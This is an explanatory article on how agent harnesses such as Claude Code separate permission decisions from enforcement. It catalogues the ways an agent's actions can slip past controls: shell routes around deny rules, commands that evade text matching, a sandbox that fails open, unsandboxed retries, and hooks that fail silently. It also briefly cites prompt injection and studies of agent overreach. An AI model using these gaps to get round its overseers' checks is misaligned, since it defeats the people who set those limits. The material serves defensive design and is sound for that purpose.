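# The gap between policy decisions and their enforcement in agent harnesses

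## How access control separates deciding from enforcing

An agent harness is the software around an AI model that passes it information, runs the actions it proposes and returns the results. A language model produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into edited files, running programs, messages and network traffic. The harness usually also holds settings that determine which of those actions may go ahead. These settings work only if some code checks each proposed action against them and some code, possibly in a different program, stops the actions they don't allow. In computer security, the policy decision point determines whether a requested action may proceed, and the policy enforcement point intercepts the action and allows or blocks it accordingly. If the two are mismatched, an agent can do something that its permissions rule out.

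This use of the word "harness" is recent. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, defines it as the runtime infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. Liu distinguishes it from the environment (the files, shells, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users). The harness is worth treating separately because some risks, such as a tool with too much access or careless handling of credentials, arise between the model's output and its effects and are hard to manage with controls on the model alone.

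### One tool call, from proposal to effect

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to correct a date in a project's configuration file. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to take an action. This call names the file-editing tool and gives the file's path, the old text and the new text, but the file on disk has not yet changed.

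The harness extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's reply and checks them against its permission rules. These are settings, found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for example, that allow, deny or require the user's approval for a class of tool calls. If a rule allows the call, the harness runs its own editing function, which requests the file from the operating system. The operating system works out which file the path leads to and checks whether the account running the harness may write to it. If so, the file is changed on disk, and the harness returns a line of text with the result to the model.

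This route had two checks. The harness compared a string of characters with a permission rule, while the operating system checked the file and the account without using the permission rules. A harness normally runs under the user's own account, so the operating system would have accepted a write to almost any file the user owns. If a permission rule is all that protects one of those files, the protection depends on the harness comparing the right thing and on there being no other way to change the file. Often there is another way, because a tool that runs shell commands can change the same file without using the editing function.

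### The reference monitor

Operating-system designers met this difficulty when people began to share computers. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances, and some with none, to work on one machine, and it commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs, whereas earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine. Against such a user, the defence had to be part of whatever controlled the running programs, and had to limit each program to the references that an outside authority had approved for its user. A coding agent that has gone wrong is in much the same position as that user, since it too has a legitimate account and can write and run programs.

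The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any program, data or device with a list of authorised types of reference. Anderson represents the list as a matrix, *A*, taken from a 1972 paper by Graham and Denning. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or program that acts, and each column stands for an object, such as a file, a device or another program. The cell *A*[*s*, *o*] holds subject *s*'s privileges over object *o*, so *s* may perform operation *r* on *o* exactly when *r* appears in that cell.

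An implementation must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter it could switch it off. It must always be invoked. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold. Anderson concludes from the second requirement that if the system suspends the check for any group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

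Anderson's example of failure is the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the supervisor to use an input or output device, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended. The supervisor didn't qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software, which was far too many to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded. The system therefore failed all three requirements. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

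The panel had little faith in testing by attack as a substitute, because an attack can show that a flaw exists but leaves the security of the system unknown if it fails. The concept also assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that physical security and communications are sound, and that the hardware works. If the system attributes a request to the wrong user, a monitor that works correctly will still apply the wrong row of the matrix. Researchers have since built monitors for AI agents that rely on the same idea and the same assumptions.

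Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's report, sets out eight design principles drawn from experience with such systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The principle also gives designers reason to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because if authority changes, something has to update the remembered result.

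The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system refuses access unless it finds a condition that permits it. They favor this default because people are more likely to notice its mistakes. If a designer leaves an entry off a list of permitted actions, someone with a legitimate need is refused and complains, and the designer corrects the list. If a designer leaves an entry off a list of forbidden actions, the system allows something it should have blocked, and in normal use people may never notice. The same choice arises when a check breaks down before reaching a result. The check can either fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which allows it.

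Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one needs a careful second look, but may turn out to be harmless. They had no method for building a large system without flaws. Such a method is hard to find, they explained, because security is a negative requirement. To prove that nobody can make unauthorised use of a system, one would have to show that its designers had anticipated every threat.

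Their simplest worked example separates deciding from enforcing. A special register in the processor holds the lowest memory address that the current program may use and the size of the program's area starting at that address. A supervisor program chooses both numbers. The hardware then checks every memory reference against them at full speed, without consulting the supervisor again. If the supervisor loads the wrong numbers, the hardware will confine the program to the wrong region just as reliably.

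### Four answers and what an enforcement point does with them

Large organisations later made the division explicit, mostly for administrative reasons. OASIS, a standards consortium, publishes the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), which includes a language for writing access policies and a model of the components that apply them. Version 3.0 dates from 2013, with corrections in 2017. OASIS has in mind a company whose personnel, legal, finance and IT departments each own part of the security policy, and whose mail, remote-access and other systems each enforce part of it. If staff configure each system separately, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and getting a single view of the safeguards in force is almost impossible. In XACML, a decision point therefore applies policy written in a common language, and the systems around it enforce the decisions.

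When somebody tries to open a record on a web server, the enforcement point in the server holds the attempt and sends a description of it to an intermediate component, the context handler. The context handler converts the description into a standard form for the decision point. If the decision point needs further facts, such as the requester's role or the record's owner, the context handler fetches those too. Once the decision point has evaluated the policy, the context handler translates its answer into the server's own format. The enforcement point carries out any duties attached to the answer and then opens the record or refuses. Enforcement points come in many forms, and without the conversion someone would have to rewrite the same policy for each of them. The conversion also means that the decision point never deals with the attempt itself, only with a description that other components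 have put together.

The decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that it found no policy whose scope matched the request. Indeterminate means that it could not decide, for instance because a policy contained an error or a fact the policy required was missing. OASIS defines three types of enforcement point, which differ in how they handle NotApplicable and Indeterminate.

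| Answer | Base type | Deny-biased type | Permit-biased type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | allows | allows | allows |
| Deny | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| NotApplicable | undefined | blocks | allows |
| Indeterminate | undefined | blocks | allows |

The deny-biased type fails closed and the permit-biased type fails open. For the base type, the standard prescribes nothing for two of the four possible answers, so two products can both conform to it and treat the same Indeterminate in opposite ways. The standard is also slightly inconsistent here, because a note in its security chapter states that an enforcement point must deny access without an explicit Permit, which is true only of the deny-biased type. ITU's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) nevertheless retains all three types, and OASIS keeps the four answers in the draft model behind version 4.0.

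Many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, so anyone may have a page that no rule mentions. OASIS warns that this is safe only if the rules match requests exactly as the server reads them. Web servers accept several spellings of the same address. If a rule forbids a page under one spelling and a request uses another, the rule doesn't match, the decision is NotApplicable, and the server delivers the forbidden page. A deny-biased enforcement point would refuse the same request.

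Some errors get past even a deny-biased enforcement point. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the database of credit records is down, XACML by default treats the missing fact as an empty set of values instead of returning Indeterminate. The check then finds no credit-risk mark, and the policy can yield a Permit that looks like any other to the enforcement point. A policy writer can prevent this by marking the fact as one that must be present, but must remember to do so.

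An answer can also carry obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must perform, such as writing a log entry. When a Permit carries obligations, base and deny-biased enforcement points may allow access only if they understand the obligations and can and will carry them out, so they must refuse access if they do not recognise one. In an agent harness, "allow, but only inside the sandbox" and "allow, once the user has confirmed" are conditional Permits of this kind. OASIS has not standardised the obligations, so the people who write the policy and the people who build the enforcement point have to agree beforehand on what each one means. When a Deny carries obligations, base and permit-biased points are to deny access "only if" they can discharge them, and the standard does not spell out what happens if they cannot.

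*Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US standards institute NIST, takes the terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" from XACML and applies them to networks. It splits the decision point into a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by configuring the enforcement point. The enforcement point opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection between a user and a resource. An XACML enforcement point waits for an answer to each request, whereas NIST's design grants access by the session, and NIST accepts that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently" and not directly before the transaction. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on example systems of this design that use commercially available products.

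NIST calls the area past the enforcement point the implicit trust zone and compares it to the gate area of an airport, where everyone counts as trusted after passing through one security checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot apply any more rules to passengers once they are past it. NIST concludes that enforcement points should be as close as possible to the resources, to keep the zone small, and that resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point, which is the network equivalent of complete mediation. A sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network a program can reach, has the same structure. Once someone sets the boundary, the program needs no further permission for what it does inside.

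### What the split buys and what it costs

OASIS stresses that separating decisions from enforcement lets people write and analyse a policy independently of the places that enforce it, and change it once for all of them. The separation also helps with Anderson's demand for smallness. A policy language with arithmetic, dates and rules for resolving conflicts cannot be very small, but the code that blocks an action can be, and engineers can examine it separately. The decision point must still meet Anderson's requirement, because it remains part of the security apparatus and an error in it does as much damage as it would in a single combined program.

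Separating decisions from enforcement can also add delay and make a system less available. If an enforcement point cannot reach the components that decide, work stops, and NIST notes that one operational error could keep an entire enterprise from functioning. Replicating those components reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. People build systems that fail open because a check that sometimes halts all work puts its operators under pressure to let work continue when the check is down.

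The decision point and the enforcement point also have to trust each other. An enforcement point that does not verify the decision point's identity may act on a forged Permit. Conversely, OASIS states that the system works only if the enforcement point can "actually enforce policy decisions". In the OASIS model, the decision point receives no message back after sending its answer, so its records can show a Deny for an action that took place.

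A 2026 article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, applies the two terms to AI systems. It argues that many enterprises can score risk, classify data and detect anomalies but have no enforcement point in the live workflow, so the workflow continues whatever those checks find. The article cites no survey or named case, so this is a practitioner's judgement and doesn't show how common the problem is. It also warns that the enforcement layer becomes a new point of failure if nobody has defined how it behaves when part of it is down.

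### Two classical failures

A check-then-use error occurs when a check was correct when made but no longer holds when the system acts on it. For example, an office print service might read files on behalf of staff. An employee submits a file name, the service confirms that she may read that file, and the job joins a queue. Five minutes later, the service opens the file by name and prints it. If a colleague has meanwhile saved a confidential salary list under that name, the service prints the list without checking whether she may read it. The error requires only a delay and a name that can come to refer to a different file, so it can happen without malice.

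A user's authority can also change between the decision and the act. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user is working with it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive. XACML addresses a small part of the problem by requiring its decision point to treat the facts it has gathered as fixed during each evaluation, so that a policy cannot test one value at the start and another at the end. The rule does not cover the interval between the decision and the act. A designer can close that interval by having the system open the file first and then check the open file, or by keeping the file unchanged until the act is over.

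The other failure is called the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its own system directory, so they gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler had the necessary permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

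Each component had worked as specified, and the check had taken place. The compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reason to send output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's system later gained a call to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. By Hardy's last count, the conditions for a program to open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

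Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one file and authorises its holder to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler holds another for the statistics file. Because the compiler never looks up a file by name, a user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it. Hardy reported that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones and ran very well, but he worked for a company that sold one. His diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that product, and NIST describes the same danger in software agents that help run networks, where an attacker who lacks the privilege for a task may be able to trick an agent that has it.

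### The condition for no gap

These works together suggest a test of whether enforcement matches policy. A Permit for the same effect must precede every effect that occurs.

Most of the difficulty is in saying what "same" means. The tuple (*s*, *b*, *r*, *o*) describes an effect in which program *s*, acting on behalf of *b*, performs operation *r* on object *o*. Each effect at time *t* requires an earlier Permit that covers all four elements and is still in force at *t*, and the enforcement point must meet any obligations the Permit carries. One Permit may cover a class of effects, as when somebody approves the boundary of a sandbox, and the effect must then fall within that class. Anderson's matrix omits *b*. Tymshare's check also omitted it, which is how the billing records were lost.

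The condition is narrower than safety. A computer that is switched off satisfies it, and so does a system that correctly enforces a bad policy. In the credit-risk example, a Permit did precede the access, but the policy handled a missing fact wrongly.

The list below groups the ways the condition can fail by where the failure occurs on the path from proposal to effect. Each failure produces an effect with no matching Permit. This grouping is not a standard one, and none of the works above gives such a list.

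The route may have had no check, meaning that nothing on it sent a request to a decision point. In GCOS III, the classical case, the supervisor ran while the memory check was suspended. An agent harness has the same defect if its rules about a file apply only to the editing tool but the shell tool can also reach the file. Better rules would not help, because no component checks them on that route.

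In other cases the check returns a Permit, or finds nothing to forbid, but the description it checked differs from the act. The web server checked one spelling of an address against its rules and delivered the page under another. The print service checked the file that a name referred to at noon and printed the file that it referred to five minutes later. The confused deputy also belongs here if we consider a description incomplete when it omits the person for whom a program acts. The operating system approved a write by the compiler to its own directory, but a customer destroyed the billing records through that write.

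A decision point can also judge the right act correctly but have no effect on it, because nothing enforces the decision. In the ISACA article, for example, the workflow continues regardless of the risk score. Failing open is the same kind of failure, since an enforcement point that treats Indeterminate as permission to proceed is acting without a Permit. An enforcement point that accepts a conditional Permit but skips the condition fails in the same way.

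Finally, the enforcing component may hold the wrong boundary or be compromised. Saltzer and Schroeder's register confines a program to the wrong region if the supervisor loads the wrong numbers, and NIST warns that a compromised policy administrator could open connections that the policy would have refused. This failure is listed separately because many enforcement points, including sandboxes, do not request a decision for each act. Somebody sets the boundary in advance, so there is no sequence of requests and answers that would reveal a mistake. Any of the other three failures can also cause this one. For example, if a program may write to the file that holds its own sandbox's settings, a permitted write can move the boundary.

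## Claude Code: permission rules above an operating-system sandbox

Claude Code checks a model's proposed actions at several points, each covering different actions. Permission rules apply to tool calls before they run. Users can also add hooks, which are their own programs that Claude Code runs before a call. An optional sandbox limits shell commands while they run. An administrator can lock the settings for all of these. Lecture slides from UT Austin sort such controls by what an agent can touch and when it must ask. Claude Code's permission rules determine both for each tool call, and the sandbox adds a limit at the operating-system level.

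### Deny, then ask, then allow

Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and asks the user before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system. Permission rules change which actions it asks about.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a user denies every command of a cloud provider's tool but allows one that only lists stored files, and Claude Code still blocks the listing. The same order holds across settings files, so a project's allow rule cannot override a user's deny rule. This suits a policy that several people write without knowing each other's rules, because nobody can accidentally allow an action that someone else has denied.

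If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Manual mode prompts the user, except for a built-in list of read-only commands. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the call instead. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes a mode that denies everything the user has not approved in advance, and another, `bypassPermissions`, that skips the prompts, though explicit ask rules still trigger them. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only inside containers or virtual machines. The mode therefore serves the same purpose as XACML's deny-biased and permit-biased types.

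Claude Code is both the decision point and the enforcement point for these rules, because it evaluates them and then runs or refuses the tool call. A rule can also fail before Claude Code evaluates it. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, if a user's or project's settings file contains a malformed rule, Claude Code skips that rule with a warning and applies the rest of the file. A malformed deny rule therefore has no effect until someone fixes it. If the whole file is invalid, Claude Code rejects and reports it.

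### Removing a tool and denying some of its uses

If a deny rule contains only a tool's name, such as the shell tool's, Claude Code removes that tool from what it sends the model, so the model cannot call it. If the rule also includes a pattern, such as commands that delete files, Claude Code leaves the tool available and compares each call with the pattern. Enforcement then depends on matching every call correctly, which removing the tool avoids.

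Removing a capability still requires knowing which other tools provide it. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, supplies its own shell tool under another name. If a deny rule covers the whole ordinary shell tool, Claude Code also applies it to Cowork's version, but it does not apply the ordinary tool's allow rules there.

Developers can put guidance for the model in a project file called CLAUDE.md, such as an instruction never to publish code to the shared repository. Claude Code passes this text to the model but does not turn it into a permission rule. If the model proposes to publish code anyway, Claude Code checks the call against the same rules it would use without the instruction. The instruction may well make such proposals rarer, but it works only by influencing the model that makes the request. That model may misread the instruction or follow a contrary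 one hidden in a web page or file, which is known as prompt injection.

### How Claude Code matches a command

A single shell call can chain several programs, so comparing the whole line with one pattern would be unsafe. Claude Code splits the line at the shell's separators and checks each part against the permission rules, so permission to run a project's tests does not extend to a command the model appends. When a match is doubtful, Claude Code generally interprets allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly.

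| Situation | For an allow rule to apply | For a deny rule to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands on one line | every part must be allowed or read-only | one matching part is enough, even inside a loop or a nested command |
| A variable set in front of the command | the variable must be on a list of safe ones | any variable may precede the command |
| A path that runs through a symbolic link (a name that points to another file) | both the requested path and the real file must match | either one is enough |
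| A relative pattern naming one directory and its contents | the directory must lie directly under the current one | the directory may lie at any depth below |

This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to text matching, so an allow rule that matches too little causes an extra prompt.

Some programs only run another program, for example with a time limit. Claude Code strips a fixed set of these wrappers from a command before matching it against the permission rules, so a rule for the inner command still applies. The set doesn't include tools that prepare a development environment or run a command inside a container. If a user allows one of those tools with a wildcard, the rule covers any command run through it, including one that deletes the project. Anthropic advises writing one rule for each inner command.

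When Claude Code cannot fully parse a command in Manual mode, it asks for approval instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because they are too long for its analysis. If a line ends in an operator with nothing after it, Claude Code does not split the line into separate commands when checking allow rules, so a rule that covers the visible command will not approve it. When a check fails in this mode, Claude Code asks the user, who decides whether to block the action.

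Claude Code's file tools are stricter and refuse to read or edit a file if Claude Code cannot work out where its path leads. When a tool opens a file after approval, it also checks that the path still leads to the location Claude Code approved, which addresses the error in the print-service example.

### A rule that denies one program

Suppose a user wants to keep an agent from sending data to the internet and writes a rule that denies curl, a command-line program for transferring data to and from web addresses. The rule blocks curl when it is called on its own, as the third command in a chain, inside a loop, behind a time-limit wrapper or after a variable assignment.

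Claude Code checks the text of a command, and many different commands can have the same effect. A rule that denies curl does not match a command that gives curl's full path or starts it through a second shell. The rule may also miss a script that calls curl, because the command that runs the script need not contain the program's name. Other programs can make the same connection too. Anthropic states that a deny rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

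Narrowing the rule to certain addresses does not help much. Anthropic says patterns that constrain a command's arguments are fragile. For example, a pattern meant to restrict curl to GitHub fails to match if an option comes before the address or the command uses a short link that redirects to GitHub.

With the sandbox on, the operating system blocks shell commands from connecting directly to the network. They have to connect through a proxy that checks the destination against a list of allowed hosts. This check applies however the command named curl, and even if a script or a different program opened the connection. The sandbox therefore covers most of what the rule missed, but it restricts destinations rather than programs, so curl can still run and reach any host on the list. For a user worried about data leaving the machine, the sandbox's policy is the closer match.

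That user also has to configure Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox and follows its own permission rules. Denying that tool does not affect the shell's connections.

Rules about files have the same limit. A rule that denies reading a file of passwords applies to the built-in file tools, to file commands that Claude Code recognises and to files named in a shell redirection. It does not stop a command that searches a whole directory without naming the file, or a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic has been extending the list of recognised routes, but the list can only cover routes that somebody has thought of. Version 2.1.257 added files that a command takes as redirected input, and version 2.1.269 added files written by tee, a utility that copies output to a file.

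Claude Code merges its file rules into the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, the operating system enforces those rules too and blocks the script. The merge goes one way, so a read restriction written only in the sandbox's settings does not affect the built-in reading tool.

A few rules look effective but don't match what the user intended. Claude Code accepts a deny rule that names its search tool and a directory, but it checks searches only against rules for reading, so the search goes ahead. A single leading slash in a path refers to a directory tied to the settings file, not to the root of the disk as most users would expect. If a user writes a rule that way in their personal settings to protect a project's secrets folder, it instead protects a folder of that name inside Claude Code's configuration directory.

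### The sandbox

The sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands that the model requests normally run inside it. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, or bubblewrap, an isolation tool for Linux. Settings and permission rules define in advance which files commands can access and which network connections they can make. The operating system blocks access to other files, and a proxy refuses other connections. Anthropic points out that these limits also cover any scripts and subprocesses that a command starts, which checking the command's text cannot do.

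By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directory the user has added. It can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to list them.

Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, the places from which it loads hooks and tools, and several files that shells, editors and Git load. This is meant to keep a permitted write from changing the sandbox boundary. Allow rules cannot override this protection. A user can remove it only by turning off file isolation altogether, which a project's own settings cannot do.

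On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. A program that does not use the proxy cannot connect at all, even to an allowed host. The list of allowed hosts starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow a new host. A strict setting makes the proxy refuse new hosts without asking.

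The proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name the program supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let code send data out. A custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic gives a stronger guarantee.

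If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing or the platform does not support it, Claude Code by default fails open and runs commands without the sandbox. Permission prompts partly make up for this, since the exemption from prompts for sandboxed commands does not cover commands that run outside the sandbox. However, allow rules still apply, including any that a user wrote assuming the sandbox would limit the damage. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead.

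A command can also run outside a working sandbox. Some tools are incompatible with the sandbox, so when a command fails inside it, the model may request to rerun the command outside. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve this. But if an allow rule matches the command, Claude Code approves the unsandboxed retry without a prompt. A user who wrote the rule to avoid prompts for a routine command has therefore also allowed it to run without the sandbox's restrictions. An ask rule for such retries restores the prompt, and another setting disables the retries.

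Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches these by their text as well, and every command in a chain has to match before the chain can run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against listing any command that executes files from the working directory, because the model could write such a file and then have it run with the user's full access.

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt. It also skips any ask rule that covers the whole shell tool, because the sandbox boundary is meant to replace the prompt. Deny rules and ask rules for particular commands still apply. This arrangement resembles NIST's implicit trust zone.

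The built-in file tools, hooks and local MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol) run outside the sandbox. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, written for its own users, the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. To put all these parts behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process in a container or in the standalone version of its sandbox.

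### Hooks before a tool call

A hook lets a user or an organisation supply its own decision point. Before a tool call, Claude Code sends the tool's name and arguments to the hook, which can be a script, a web service or a prompt to another model. The hook can return allow, deny, ask or defer. Defer pauses the call so that another program can resolve it later. If several hooks disagree, deny has priority, followed by defer, ask and allow. A hook can block a call that an allow rule would permit, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule.

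The hook only returns an answer, and Claude Code does the blocking. A hook script can block a call by exiting with code 2. Code 1 usually signals failure on Unix systems, but Claude Code treats it as a non-blocking error unless the script also printed a valid decision. The call also normally goes on to the permission rules if the script is missing, crashes or times out. A mistyped file name is therefore enough to disable a security hook, and the only sign is a notice in the session's transcript.

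Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to make these failures stop the call by setting `onFailure` to `block` for scripts and web services, but they have to do so for each hook. Some failures can block the call even without this setting. A failed script can do so on Windows machines without Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, and a hook supplied through Anthropic's software kit for building agents does so when it times out. The same failing script may therefore let a command through on one developer's machine and stop it on another's.

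Hooks also do not run on every route. If a user mentions a file in a prompt with the @ sign, Claude Code by default inserts the contents without a tool call, so no tool-call hook runs. A deny rule for reading the file still applies. A hook set up only for the Bash tool never runs on a Windows machine where Claude Code offers PowerShell instead.

Anthropic's advice on hooks and permission rules is somewhat circular. It recommends hooks when rules cannot express what a user wants to block, but it recommends rules for enforcing a firm allow or deny, because the optional filter that selects which commands trigger a hook is only best-effort. A user can omit the filter and have the hook inspect every shell command, but the hook still checks text and has the same difficulty with scripts as a deny rule.

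Plugins known as mods can sometimes override deny rules. Their code runs as part of Claude Code itself and can answer after the hooks have finished. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked if the machine has no administrator settings and no Team or Enterprise login is in use. If either is present, the refusal stands by default. A mod with this power is part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny as the rest of it, as Anderson concluded about programs exempt from checking.

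### Settings fixed by an administrator

An organisation can deploy managed settings to its developers' machines. These take precedence over user and project settings, and one of them makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other source. Managed settings let the organisation decide the policy, but they add no enforcement point, because Claude Code still has to read and apply them. Claude Code applies a repository's allow rules only after the user has accepted a dialog about trusting the folder. It applies the repository's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only add restrictions.

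An organisation can deliver managed settings from a server, through device-management software or as a file. If several of these sources reach one machine, Claude Code by default applies the highest-ranked one that sets any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. If the server delivers even one unrelated setting, the deny rules in a file can therefore have no effect. Claude Code gives no warning when this happens, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

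Claude Code handles faulty managed settings differently depending on the setting. It drops most invalid entries with a warning and keeps enforcing the valid ones, but it ignores the whole file if the file is not valid JSON. Some settings fail closed. For example, Claude Code treats an invalid list of permitted MCP servers as empty, so no servers can load. It drops a wholly invalid list of forbidden servers because, by Anthropic's reasoning, failing closed would block servers the policy never named. Limits on which version of Claude Code may run fail open by design, so that a bad policy update cannot stop the program from starting. If an organisation uses a helper program to compute its policy and the helper returns an error at startup, Claude Code does not start.

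An administrator can require the sandbox by turning it on, making Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, and disabling retries outside it. Claude Code then ignores any repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. Developers can still exclude commands or add writable directories in their personal settings, and commands they type themselves usually run outside the sandbox. These settings protect against the agent and the repository more than against the developer, who could open an ordinary terminal anyway. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can also edit the managed settings file. None of these settings apply to a different tool that calls the same model.

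## Approval prompts and the classifier that replaced them in Claude Code

When Claude Code prompts for approval in Manual mode, the user decides and Claude Code enforces the decision. Even flawless enforcement can protect very little if the user approves prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents data suggesting that many users do so. It also announces that auto mode's classifier, a second model, would make these decisions by default.

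### What the approval figures show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The comparison is loose, because people reject a plan when they see a danger or when they just want a different approach.

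Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command to an interpreter such as Python or Node, and it considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule.

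A rule that allows an interpreter to run also allows any code passed to it. Suppose an agent writes a short Python script to rename some images. The user approves it, tires of similar prompts and allows every command that starts Python. A week later the agent writes a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file. The command matches the rule, so Claude Code runs it without a prompt. A Permit covers the effect, so decision and enforcement agree, but the user had only considered renaming images.

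A prompt for a single command can be just as uninformative. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. If so, a harness should not treat it as a preference for making the same decision automatically in future.

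### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

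The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110 commands, so requiring approval from the tester as well as the classifier would have reduced the number of dangerous commands allowed only from 116 to 110. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

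The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a study environment could do lasting harm. A developer responsible for a live database might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. For both reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how much developers catch at work. The decline within sessions is more informative because the stakes stayed the same throughout, although testers who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. The danger was also visible in the swapped commands themselves, which favours any reviewer that reads every one. The study did not cover commands that are dangerous only because of what the user meant.

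Other conditions give very different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. They saw few prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants saw fewer prompts but were no stricter, blocking 54% of the seven.

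Yan also let a third group write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up, and blocked less overreach than the people who had written no rules.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

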